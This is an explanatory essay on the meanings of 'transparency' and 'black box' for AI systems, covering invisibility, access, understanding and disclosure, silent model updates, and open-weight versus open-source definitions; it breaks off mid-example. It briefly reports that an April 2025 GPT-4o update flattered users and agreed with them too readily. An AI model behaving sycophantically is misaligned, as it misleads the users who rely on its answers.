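# What "transparency" and "black box" mean in discussions of AI systems

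## What people claim when they call an AI system transparent or a black box

People often use "transparent" and "black box" to describe how much they can see of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, but neither term has a single meaning. A software engineer who calls an update "transparent to the user" means that nobody will notice it, while a campaigner who writes that the algorithm behind a city's welfare payments should be transparent means that anybody should be able to inspect it. The usual complaint is that a system is a "black box", meaning that people can see what goes into it and what comes out, but not what happens in between. Engineers used that term long before AI researchers did.

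A study of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, cited in *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020), found that transparency was the most common principle. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) calls transparency a "suitcase word", a word with several distinct meanings, so people who use it can seem to agree when they do not. For example, a company that publishes a summary of its training data and a researcher who works out how a neural network adds two numbers can both claim to have made AI more transparent, even though their work doesn't overlap.

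### The parts of an AI system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models from systems. A model is the program that turns an input into an output, and a system is one or more models plus whatever a company adds to make them usable, such as a chat window. People often call either one "the AI", but a company can be open about one while keeping the other private.

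Source code consists of the human-readable instructions that programmers write. In a conventional program, such as one that calculates pensions, the code contains the rules, so a patient reader can work out from it why a pension came out as it did. Most current AI models are neural networks, which learn from examples. Programmers write code that feeds the network training data, such as a large body of text or images, and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A large model has billions of weights. Because they hold what the network has learned, a reader can't tell much from the code alone about how the model will treat a particular case. Larsson and Heintz argue, for example, that discrimination tends to arise from the way data and algorithm combine, and that a review of the code is unlikely to reveal it.

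When somebody types a question into a chatbot, the network passes numbers from layer to layer and ends by assigning a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. These numbers are the model's internal activity, and they differ with each input. The software then picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The user sees only the chosen words, but the hidden numbers can matter too. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the model was in its first answer. Most methods of estimating that confidence need the probabilities. A doctor could ask the chatbot how sure it is, but the figure in its reply may not match the probabilities the network computed.

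Companies also put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message, for example to supply recent facts or set a tone. Michaelov and colleagues list other additions: filters that block some outputs, web search, customisation based on earlier chats, and "reasoning" text that the system produces but keeps hidden. Language models are very sensitive to small changes in their prompts, so an outsider who finds that one chatbot outperforms another cannot tell whether the models differ or only the additions do.

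The outputs users want from an AI system depend on decisions by people at the company about which data to collect, what to test and when to release the system. Inspecting the software would not reveal those decisions, because any record of them is in memos and minutes.

The company that develops a model can normally see all of these parts. A business customer that builds a product on the model sends it requests through a programming interface and gets outputs back. The customer usually writes its own instructions for the model but does not see the weights or the training data. Users of that product see their own questions and the answers, but usually not the instructions. Regulators can read whatever the company publishes, and can see more where a law entitles them to ask or the company agrees to show them. The public can see the published documents and any outputs that users share.

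With an open-weight model, unlike a closed one, anyone can download the weights and, given enough computing power, run the model and watch its internal activity. The training data usually still stays private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of the companies that develop large general-purpose models, found that they disclosed least about training data, the computing power used for training, and what happens once a model is in use.

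### Two dictionary meanings and four senses

Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, an Alan Turing Institute guide for the British public sector, begins with two dictionary meanings of "transparent". An object is transparent if one can see clearly through it, and a situation or process is transparent if people can justify and explain it because it is "open to inspection and free from secrets". The first meaning is still the main one in the natural sciences. Larsson and Heintz counted journal articles that use the word and found the most in physics, almost 17,000.

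Leslie argues that AI ethics needs both meanings of transparency. In Leslie's account, seeing through a system means being able to know how and why a model behaved as it did. Openness to inspection means being able to show that the system's design and results are ethically permissible, fair and safe. This second definition is too broad, because an inspector may find that a system with nothing hidden still treats people unfairly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this distinction in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is hard to establish whether an opaque system is.

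Engineers and critics of algorithms use "transparent" in different senses, though both come from the idea of being see-through. When engineers call an update transparent, they mean that users don't notice it, just as someone looking at a garden through a clean window doesn't notice the glass. Critics of algorithms use the word for a system whose workings people can see, like a watch with a glass back.

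Most claims that an AI system is transparent use one of four senses of the word. In the invisibility sense, a tool or change is transparent when its user does not notice it. In the access sense, a system is transparent when outsiders can obtain and inspect its code, weights or training data. In the understanding sense, it is transparent when someone can understand how it turns inputs into outputs. In the disclosure sense, it is transparent when its maker or operator provides facts about it.

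Software that shows files from a distant computer in the same folders as the user's own is transparent in the invisibility sense. The sociologist Sherry Turkle has traced how this use of the word spread with the personal computer. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) uses the access sense when it states that a perfectly transparent system would share all its source code and training data. The paper adds that a model need not be entirely transparent to be interpretable, so people could understand a model without full access to it. Access also doesn't guarantee understanding, since a person who downloads a model's weights gets a very large file of numbers and may not understand the model any better.

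Standards bodies tend to define transparency as disclosure. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) defines it as the property of a system that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". By this definition, the same software could be transparent at one company but not at another, depending on what each tells stakeholders. The standard has headings for labour practices and environmental effects as well as for models and datasets, so the information need not concern the software at all.

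Bengio and colleagues divide the subject differently, using two terms. By "algorithmic transparency" they mean how far people can know the factors behind an output, including the model's inner workings, its training data and what it would have decided in other circumstances. By "institutional transparency" they mean how far organisations make information public, for example by sharing training data or reporting on safety measures. Sharing differs from reporting because outsiders can check data they have, but must take the company's word for a description of it.

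### Interpretability, explainability and opacity

Interpretability is how well people can understand a model's internal workings, and the word also refers to research that tries to improve that understanding. Explainability is how well someone can give a particular audience reasons for a system's outputs, so it depends on the audience in a way that interpretability does not. An engineer's account of which weights contributed to a refused loan may be correct but useless to the applicant, and an account that satisfies the applicant may not match what the model did.

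Authors distinguish interpretability from explainability in different ways. For NIST, explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. In NIST's summary, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. An engineer who traces the refused loan through the network is therefore working on interpretability as Bengio and colleagues define it, but on explainability as NIST defines it. NIST is revising the framework that contains these definitions, so they may change. In the meantime, a contract or law that requires "interpretability" ought to specify what the requirement covers.

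Opacity is a lack of access, understanding or disclosure, and the remedy depends on which is missing. People use "black box" for three different situations. A company may keep its code and data as trade secrets, which it could remedy by releasing them. A user may lack the training to read what the company has released. Or the model itself may be hard to understand. Bengio and colleagues write that even developers, who have full access, often find it hard to predict how models acquire new capabilities and why they behave in certain ways. Larsson and Heintz trace the appeal of these terms to an old habit of speaking about knowledge as sight, in which light and clarity are good and the dark is bad. They think this gives "transparency" a favourable connotation that can influence debates about regulation before anyone has asked what a given measure would reveal.

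### Four questions to put to a claim of transparency

One can clarify a claim that an AI system is transparent by asking what is revealed, who reveals it, to whom, and why.

The parts listed above are the possible answers to "what". "Who" matters because a company that describes its own system chooses which facts to include. An outside researcher who has the weights can test some of those facts independently. Larsson and Heintz cite studies in which openness failed or backfired. In one study, of American data brokers (firms that trade in personal information), transparency as a policy risked creating only "an illusion of reform".

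*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on whom AI transparency serves, covering 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI models or products, and 56 who work on AI policy. Many companies publish system cards, documents that anyone can read about a system's data, tests and limitations. About 73% of the builders and 68% of the policy group knew of system cards or had used them, compared with 29% of the users. Only 28% of users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. The figures for the policy group are the least reliable, because the team recruited most of that group through personal contacts. The gap between users and builders is more reliable, since both groups came mainly from the same online recruitment platform.

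People also want to see different things depending on what they are doing. Smith and colleagues asked users to pick the three features they would find most useful, first for a low-stakes request and then for a question about health. The share who picked a statement of what the system should and should not do rose from 12% to 44%. Auditors have other needs, such as ISO/IEC's example of checking whether a system meets formal requirements. Some purposes are reasons not to show everything to everyone. Leslie wants public bodies to be as open as possible but makes an exception for analyses that would teach people how to cheat a public service.

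The answers can differ even within one product, as with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Its web and phone apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, the version used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Anthropic itself therefore discloses one version of one part of the system, and anyone who knows it exists can look it up. Anthropic explains what the prompt is for, such as supplying up-to-date information and encouraging factual discussion, but gives no reason for making it public. The text would help a user who wonders where one of Claude's habits comes from, but it would be less help to a scientist whose experiment used web search.

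Claude's instructions are partly transparent in the disclosure sense. Michaelov and colleagues found that Claude was one of the few closed chatbots whose makers released any of the system prompt. Claude is not transparent in the access sense, because Anthropic does not offer its weights for download. It is partly transparent in the understanding sense, since anyone who reads English can follow the prompt but cannot learn from it how the network turns it into a reply. The system prompt is highly transparent in the invisibility sense, because most people who chat with Claude will never notice that it is there or that Anthropic changes it from time to time.

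Anyone can download the weights of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and run it on their own machines with their own instructions and no prompt from the company. But they don't get the data that DeepSeek trained it on.

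## Transparency as invisibility to the user

In the invisibility sense, a tool or change is transparent when users do not notice it. This sense is defined most exactly in engineers' work on distributed systems, in which separate computers work together. *A brief introduction to distributed systems* (van Steen and Tanenbaum, 2016) defines such a system as a collection of independent computing elements that "appears to its users as a single coherent system". In the paper's usage, a distributed system is transparent to the extent that its users do not notice the separate computers.

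### How software hides a network

A layer of software called middleware hides most of the network's workings from the user. It runs on every computer in the system, between the operating system and the applications, and offers every application the same commands. Suppose an employee opens a report in a shared folder. The word processor requests the file by name, as it would a file on the employee's own disk. The middleware looks up which machines hold the file, picks one, sends a request over the network and converts the reply into a form the word processor can read. If no reply comes, it tries another machine that holds a copy. The employee sees only the report opening, perhaps a little later than usual.

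Engineers have a name for each thing the layer hides. Citing an ISO standard, van Steen and Tanenbaum list the seven types of transparency they consider most important, and four apply to the shared folder. Access transparency hides differences in how machines represent data and how programs reach it. Location transparency hides where the file is, replication transparency hides that there are several copies, and failure transparency hides a machine's failure and the system's recovery. "Access transparency" is unrelated to the access sense of transparency, since a system can have it even if outsiders cannot read its code.

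Location transparency depends mainly on names. A web address doesn't show which building the server is in, so the owner can move the site to another data centre without visitors noticing. Replication transparency needs the same kind of name, because all the copies have to share one.

Failures are the hardest thing to hide, because software often can't tell a failed machine from a slow one. A browser that gets no reply eventually reports that the page is unavailable, and the user can't tell whether the server is down or the network is congested. Repeated attempts to reach a broken server also slow the whole system down, and van Steen and Tanenbaum think it is sometimes better to give up early or let the user cancel. Distance also limits what software can hide. A message from San Francisco to Amsterdam takes at least about 35 milliseconds, and in practice several hundred. If copies of data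 on different continents must always match, a single change can take seconds, and software can't hide that delay.

Programmers are users of this layer too, and hiding the network from them can do harm. In *A Note on Distributed Computing*, Waldo, Wyant and colleagues (1994) criticised systems that let a programmer write the same code whether two parts of a program were on one machine or on different continents. Programmers were supposed to design the application first and deal with speed and breakdowns afterwards. Remote calls at the time took at least ten thousand times as long as local ones. Waldo and colleagues accepted that faster hardware and better tools might one day hide that difference, but they thought partial failure, in which one machine stops while the others carry on, was a deeper problem. If another machine doesn't answer, a program may be unable to determine whether that machine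 did the work. Programmers who believe that remote calls are like local ones won't write code for that case, and their users will run into the failure. The programmer who wrote the word processor therefore needs to know the network is there, even though the employee with the report is better off not noticing it.

### From the open hood to the Macintosh

The personal computer introduced a wider public to the use of "transparent" to mean invisible. In an essay for The American Prospect in the later 1990s, Turkle recalled a first programming course at Harvard in 1978. The professor called the computer a giant calculator and promised that its rules were crystal clear. Around 1980, most people who called a computer transparent meant that they could "open the hood" and poke around, as they could with a car. Users then had to type exact instructions, which encouraged this understanding of the word.

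Apple's Macintosh, which went on sale in 1984, put icons and windows between the user and the machine. Its users also called it transparent, but they meant that they could see how to open a document or start a program without knowing what happened beneath the screen. In *What Are We Thinking About When We Are Thinking About Computers?*, Turkle calls this "a kind of transparency enabled by complexity and opacity". One user told Turkle that installing a program on an older DOS machine had meant fiddling with things, whereas the Macintosh "told me to stay on the surface".

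Turkle found the same shift at the Computer Museum in Boston. In 1990 the museum opened a computer large enough to walk through, where visitors could follow a command from a route-planning program down through layers of software to the electrons on a chip. Many visitors missed the idea of layers. When the museum updated the exhibit in 1995, its director, Oliver Strimpel, wanted to explain the layers better, but the younger staff preferred to explain what a disk drive or a CD-ROM player was for, and they prevailed. The new version left out the idea of an algorithm. A teacher who took classes there complained that the children were "used to the computer as a black box".

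Some of the people Turkle interviewed thought this had a drawback. A physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that students now bought simulations instead of building them, and that if the assumptions behind one were flawed, they "wouldn't even know where or how to look for the problem".

Turkle worked from interviews and observation, which are good evidence that both uses existed but weaker evidence of how common each was. She wrote that the Macintosh meaning had taken over in talk about computers and in everyday language. That meaning has lasted in computing. Turilli and Floridi, in *The ethics of information transparency* (2009), remarked that in computer science the word is more likely to mean "a condition of information invisibility". The older meaning is still used outside computing, where campaigners who want a transparent welfare algorithm are asking to see how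 it works inside. Racoceanu and colleagues give this clash as one of their reasons for dropping the word from research on explaining AI.

### Tools that disappear in skilled use

Philosophers also call a tool transparent when its user stops paying attention to it. A practised carpenter driving in a nail, for example, thinks about the nail and hardly notices the hammer. In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler (2018) traces the claim that tools disappear from an expert's conscious experience to Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, two philosophers who studied the structure of experience. The claim has also influenced user interface design.

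Andrada, Clowes and Smart call this "transparency-in-use" in *Varieties of Transparency*. It depends on the user's skill as well as the design, so the same device can be transparent to one person and a constant distraction to another. For a device that conveys information to be transparent, the user must read what it shows without effort and operate it fluently. A driver who knows every symbol on a digital map but has to hunt for the button that changes the route has only the first of these skills.

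Wheeler uses a term from psychology, "double dissociation", to say that not noticing a tool and understanding it can each occur without the other. Most people who type on a phone pay no attention to the software that predicts their next word, and couldn't explain how it works. A watchmaker may know the purpose of every gear in a watch, but still notice the watch instead of the time when it has stopped. A company that shows its customers using an AI assistant effortlessly has therefore given no evidence that anyone understands the assistant.

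Andrada and colleagues distinguish seeing through a tool from seeing into it, which they call "reflective transparency". One of its three subtypes, information transparency, is the disclosure of facts about the system, such as its algorithms and training data. Another, material transparency, covers the hardware, energy and labour behind the system. They cite a 2019 estimate that training some AI systems can emit as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes.

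Transformational transparency concerns what a technology does to its users. People who always navigate by satellite may get worse at finding their own way without connecting the two. This subtype fits poorly with the access, understanding and disclosure senses, which all concern the system or its maker. A company could publish all its code, weights and training data and still leave its customers unaware that they were losing a skill, because detecting that loss would require studying the customers.

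Inspecting a system takes attention, but a system is invisible to its user only when their attention is elsewhere, so the two kinds of transparency can conflict. Andrada and colleagues use Google Maps to argue that one product can still offer both. A driver needs directions that don't distract. While planning the trip, the same person may want to know why the software recommends one road and to change how it selects routes. They contrast this with EdgeRank, the algorithm that selected which posts Facebook users saw. Users could keep up with their friends without noticing the algorithm, but they had little means of inspecting or adjusting it.

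Making a system invisible at some times and open to inspection at others works if users know when to look. A driver knows that the navigation software picked the route, but someone whose chatbot changed overnight may have no reason to suspect a change.

### When a model changes behind an unchanged name

A customer who uses an AI model addresses requests to a model name, such as "Claude Sonnet 4", and the company's software passes each request to one of many machines. The customer doesn't know which machine replied or whether another one failed first, so the service has location, replication and failure transparency. This does no harm when the customer opens a report in a shared folder, because every copy of the report has the same text. But an AI company can put a new model or new instructions behind the same name, which changes the answers.

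Infrastructure that users can't see can also change a system's answers by accident. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic says it runs Claude on several makers' chips and aims to give users the same quality on all of them. From 5 August 2025, a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Users complained of worse answers but could not tell whether the cause was the model, the servers or their own prompts.

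Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses "update opacity" to mean users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour. Under the paper's stricter definition, it occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. This differs from an ordinary failure to understand a model, which concerns a single version at one time.

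Hatherley does not think developers should stop updating models. Models get worse when conditions no longer match their training data, a problem called dataset shift. For example, a hospital may change its record-keeping software, or wealthier people with different illnesses may move into the area. Retraining on new data can correct for this, but it can also alter the model in unintended ways, since even the order of the training examples can affect the result.

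Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. The developer then updates the system, and it gives a different diagnosis for a second patient who matches the first in every relevant respect. The newer version is not always better, so the doctor has to choose between the two answers without knowing why they differ. Hatherley worries that tired doctors will assume the latest version is right.

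People also learn from experience when to rely on a system. Hatherley cites Bansal and colleagues (2019), who found that updates disrupted this knowledge and that the joint performance of people and model fell sharply until the people adjusted. An update that makes a model more accurate can therefore lead to worse decisions for a while.

Human experts also change their minds without telling anyone, and one might object that people accept this. Hatherley partly agrees. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice to hospital staff on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, and doctors grew confused and distrustful. But a colleague can explain a change of advice when asked, and usually affects fewer decisions than a widely used model does. People can now ask a chatbot why its advice changed and will usually get an answer, which may make the first difference look weak. But the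 chatbot has no access to what the earlier version computed, so its answer may be wrong.

The best-known measurement of such changes, now mainly of historical interest, is *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. One task in the revised paper was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from about 50% to 76%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

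Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the study had measured behaviour, not ability. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers as well, they found that the March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so neither was working out the answer. In the programming test, the June model had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running directly, and the study had not checked whether the code was correct. The objection is sound as far as ability goes, but business software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would still have broken.

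OpenAI itself documented a later case. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes gave too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates.

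Companies can also switch models during a conversation. In September 2025 some ChatGPT users noticed that replies did not seem to come from the model they had chosen. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, confirmed that the service was moving some sensitive and emotional conversations to a different model, one message at a time. He added that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked, which helps only users who already suspect a switch.

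In 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, to three changes in the software around the model. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in March to make replies faster. A bug also made the assistant lose track of its earlier reasoning, and in April a new instruction to write more briefly made its code worse. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected.

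### What fixed versions and change logs can do

Many companies let business customers request a dated version of a model, whose weights the company promises not to change. Customers can then test a new version on their own tasks before switching. Dated versions also help researchers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou could compare the March and June versions because OpenAI still offered both.

Fixing a model's version doesn't fix everything that affects its output. In the Claude Code case, the weights stayed the same, and the trouble came from the settings and instructions around them. The faulty routing of August 2025 also changed what customers got from a model whose name and weights had not changed. People who use a chatbot through an app usually can't choose a dated version, and companies eventually retire old versions, which forces everyone to change at once. In a hospital, a fixed version also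 becomes less accurate as patients and equipment change.

Developers could instead limit how much each update disturbs its users. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score proposed by Bansal and colleagues. It measures the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version is right in 80 cases out of 100, and the new one corrects all 20 mistakes but makes 10 new ones. Accuracy rises to 90%, but the compatibility score is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, and a doctor who had learned to trust the system in those 80 cases will now be misled in 10 of them. A developer can aim for a higher score, usually by giving up some of the improvement in accuracy. Calculating the score also requires agreed right answers, and some conditions, such as sepsis, have no universally accepted test.

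Change logs tell users about an update without altering the model. Hatherley considers "update cards", which would report new accuracy figures, changes in the training data and newly discovered weaknesses. They would be hard to maintain for a system that changes every other day. They would also describe the model in general, but the doctor wants to know why this patient got a different diagnosis. Existing methods for explaining a single output don't help much, because they cover only the current version. Hatherley suggests developing explanations that compare two versions, but expects them to be approximate and to give busy people more to read.

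A company can only log the changes it knows about. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. An announcement written on the day of release would probably have described the update as an improvement.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which updates a provider must tell users about. It argues that announcing every update would overwhelm users with detail, while announcing none would leave them relying on habits that no longer fit the system. Before release, the provider chooses a set of measurements, such as accuracy, robustness and how well human oversight works. It records their values at release and after each update, and must tell users about an update if the distance between the two sets of values exceeds a threshold. The simplest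 measure of distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The rule covers updates that leave the system within its approved limits, since larger changes would already require a new assessment or a return to the old version.

Ferrario and Hatherley's main example is an imaginary system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait. After eight months the hospitals' scanners get new software, and the provider retrains the model to match. Overall accuracy rises slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases change category more often. They say that a line in a general change log would be useless, because nobody reads one during an emergency. They propose a short notice on the screen that doctors already use, stating that recommendations for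 patients over 75 may differ, with a fuller summary one tap away and a detailed record for auditors.

The proposal depends heavily on what the provider measures. If it tracked only overall accuracy, the stroke update would barely change the figure, and the rule would not require a notice. Measuring only from the release date can also miss large changes between versions. Suppose the provider tracks the share of patients recommended for transfer, which is 30% at release, and sets the threshold at 5 percentage points. One update raises the share to 34% and the next lowers it to 26%. Neither figure is more than 5 points from the original, so the provider announces nothing, even though the staff have seen the share fall 8 points overnight. The provider would catch this if it also compared each version with the previous one. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measurements and thresholds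 to each field, and the rule has not yet been shown to help doctors in practice.

### When hiding a change serves users and when it wrongs them

Hiding a change serves users when the result they rely on stays the same. If a server in another city fails and a second one takes over, users lose nothing by not knowing. A notice would interrupt their work and give them nothing to act on, and users who got such notices often would start to ignore the important ones.

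The case for hiding an update from users is weaker when the update changes the results, and weaker still when people have built habits or software around the old ones. Andrada and colleagues distinguish the basic ability to act from the ability to reflect on how one acts and change it. An unnoticed tool helps people act, but when an update makes their old habits unreliable, they need to reflect and adjust, which they can't do if they don't know that anything has changed. For example, a programmer who doesn't know that Claude Code now reasons less by default may spend a week rewriting prompts instead of raising the setting.

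Someone who chooses or pays for a particular model and gets another has not received what they chose, even if the substitute is just as good. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a different model handles distressed users more safely. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose exactly what triggers a switch, since people could use the details to avoid it, but it could still tell users when a switch happens. Laws that require companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI do not solve this problem, because a user can know that ChatGPT is an AI without knowing that the model has changed.

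Silence about an update also makes it harder to assign responsibility afterwards. Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a junior doctor who, four days after the stroke update, follows the system's advice to keep an elderly patient under observation. The patient needed a transfer and gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that anyone told the doctor what had changed.

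## Transparency as access to code, weights and training data

A hospital that runs a diagnostic model on its own computers has its own copy of the weights, so the developer cannot change the model unless someone at the hospital installs a new version. This benefit of transparency, in the sense of access, does not require anyone at the hospital to understand the weights. It is harder to find out whether the model treats some patients unfairly, and how much access helps depends on which parts the developer has released.

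### What each part lets an outsider do

Inference code passes an input through a trained network and returns the output. Someone with both the inference code and the weights can run the model on their own machines, ask it the same question many times, record its internal activity and check the developer's test scores. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. This costs far less than training a model from scratch.

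Training code is the software that prepared the data and set the weights. It shows what the developers trained the model to do and what they filtered out of the data. Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds the sickest patients, but the developers trained it to predict which patients would cost the most. Someone could spot that by reading the training code, but almost certainly not by reading the weights.

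An outsider who has the training data can check what the model learned from. A novelist can search it for their own books, and a researcher can search it for the questions in a published test, since a model that saw them in training may get a high score from memory. Someone with the data, the training code and enough computing power can also try to reproduce the model, although the result will probably be similar rather than identical.

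Logs are records of what a system did while in use. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) says that auditing a system will generally require them. Its example is a partly self-driving car that fails to slow for a cyclist. Investigators would need a detailed record of how the car made its decisions, while the driver only needed a warning that the car had not recognised the cyclist. Investigators with the car's code and weights could test how it behaves in similar situations, but they would need the log to know what its sensors registered that day.

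Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, found little agreement on which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient for transparency. There may be no general answer, because different people need different kinds of access. A crash investigator, for example, may need a self-driving car's logs but not its training data.

### Open-weight and open-source models

In ordinary software, "open source" has had a fairly settled meaning since the late 1990s. An open-source program comes with its source code, and anyone may use, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains that definition, published a separate one for AI in October 2024. Under the AI definition, people must be free to study, modify and share the system, and to use it for any purpose. The developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running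 the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lets developers keep some training data private, but they must share any data that others may legally copy and pass on. If the data is on public websites or for sale, they must say where to get it. If they can't share it, as with patient records, they must describe it in enough detail that, for example, a hospital could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

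An open-weight model needs only downloadable weights, so it can easily fall short of this definition. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition and found that Pythia and OLMo, both built for research, passed. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts, had incompatible licences, or both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and reports that none included the information about data that the definition requires. It also mentions an exception outside the usual companies, a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code.

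A licence can prevent a model from counting as open source even when its components are available. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives examples of such licence conditions. Some developers require large companies to sign a separate agreement, some require a brand name on products built with the model, and some forbid certain uses. The distinction between open-source and open-weight models confuses even specialists. Sapkota, Raza and Karkee (2025), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility*, set out to separate the two, yet they use Llama as an example of both.

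Critics of the new definition object mainly that it allows private training data. Schneier (2024) argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that the training data is a neural network's source code, because developers program the network with it, and that a definition allowing secret data therefore makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative disagrees. It points out that people write a program such as the Linux kernel line by line, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training, often unpredictably, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily start from its data.

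The Open Source Initiative is largely right about modifying a system. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made its Kimi K3.1 Pro model by training the earlier Kimi K3 further, and an outsider with K3's weights could do something similar. But the definition also includes the freedom to study a system, which depends much more on the data. The Open Source Initiative itself says that openly shared data is the best way to let users study a system. Schneier's objection therefore has merit, even if "source code" is not quite the right name for training data.

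In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) objects that the public can't reproduce a system without its training data. Kühn says the Open Source Initiative refused to require the data because it saw no point in a definition that no existing system could meet. Yet Lambert lists Pythia and OLMo as models that came with their data, so a definition requiring published data would have covered at least a few. It would have covered fewer if it had also required a free licence for every text in the data, which Kühn considers the ideal.

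The best argument for letting developers keep training data private is that they may have no legal right to publish it. All Things Open, a site about open-source technology, notes that European Union law lets developers train on some copyrighted material but does not let them redistribute it. A developer who had to publish all training data could use only data that anyone may redistribute, which would rule out most medical records.

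A year after the definition appeared, FOSS Force (2025) interviewed two of its first critics, and neither had changed their mind. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, said that most AI companies had not accepted the Open Source Initiative as an authority. Amanda Brock, who runs the British organisation OpenUK, thinks people can define openness usefully only for separate parts of an AI system, such as software, data and weights. Her approach would suit anyone who wants to know what they can download, because a label such as "open weights, private data" is hard to misread.

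### What Moonshot released with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and programming interface in October 2026 and released the weights in early November. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the model 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Kimi K3 is the same size, and its download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). Very few people own a computer that could run a model this large, so most outsiders who want a copy that Moonshot doesn't control will have to rent access to one from a hosting company. Willison found seven providers offering K3 on the day its weights came out.

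Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives commands for running the model with widely used free software and lists a licence specific to that model. Under the licence for K3, a company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. That condition alone would stop K3 from counting as open source. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently called K3 "open weight", but Lv (2026) reported the release as open source in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

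Outsiders know much less about how Moonshot trained the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the improvement over K3 to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. It says the tasks came from "hundreds of downstream domains", but someone who downloads the weights does not get the tasks or the rules for scoring them. With K3, Moonshot had also published a technical report and, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), parts of its infrastructure code, including a library for communication within the model and tools for running AI agents. Engineers can reuse this code, but they can't rebuild K3 from it. Lambert classes the Kimi models as open-weight, in contrast to models that come with their training data and code.

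An outsider can therefore run and fine-tune K3.1 Pro but can't reproduce it or fully check some of Moonshot's claims about it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training data before it released the weights. Outsiders can use the weights to test how well the model hacks, but they would need the data to confirm what Moonshot removed.

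### Two small networks with every number in view

Even complete access to the weights leaves most of the work to the reader, as a very small network shows. Network A takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes its output y in three steps:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
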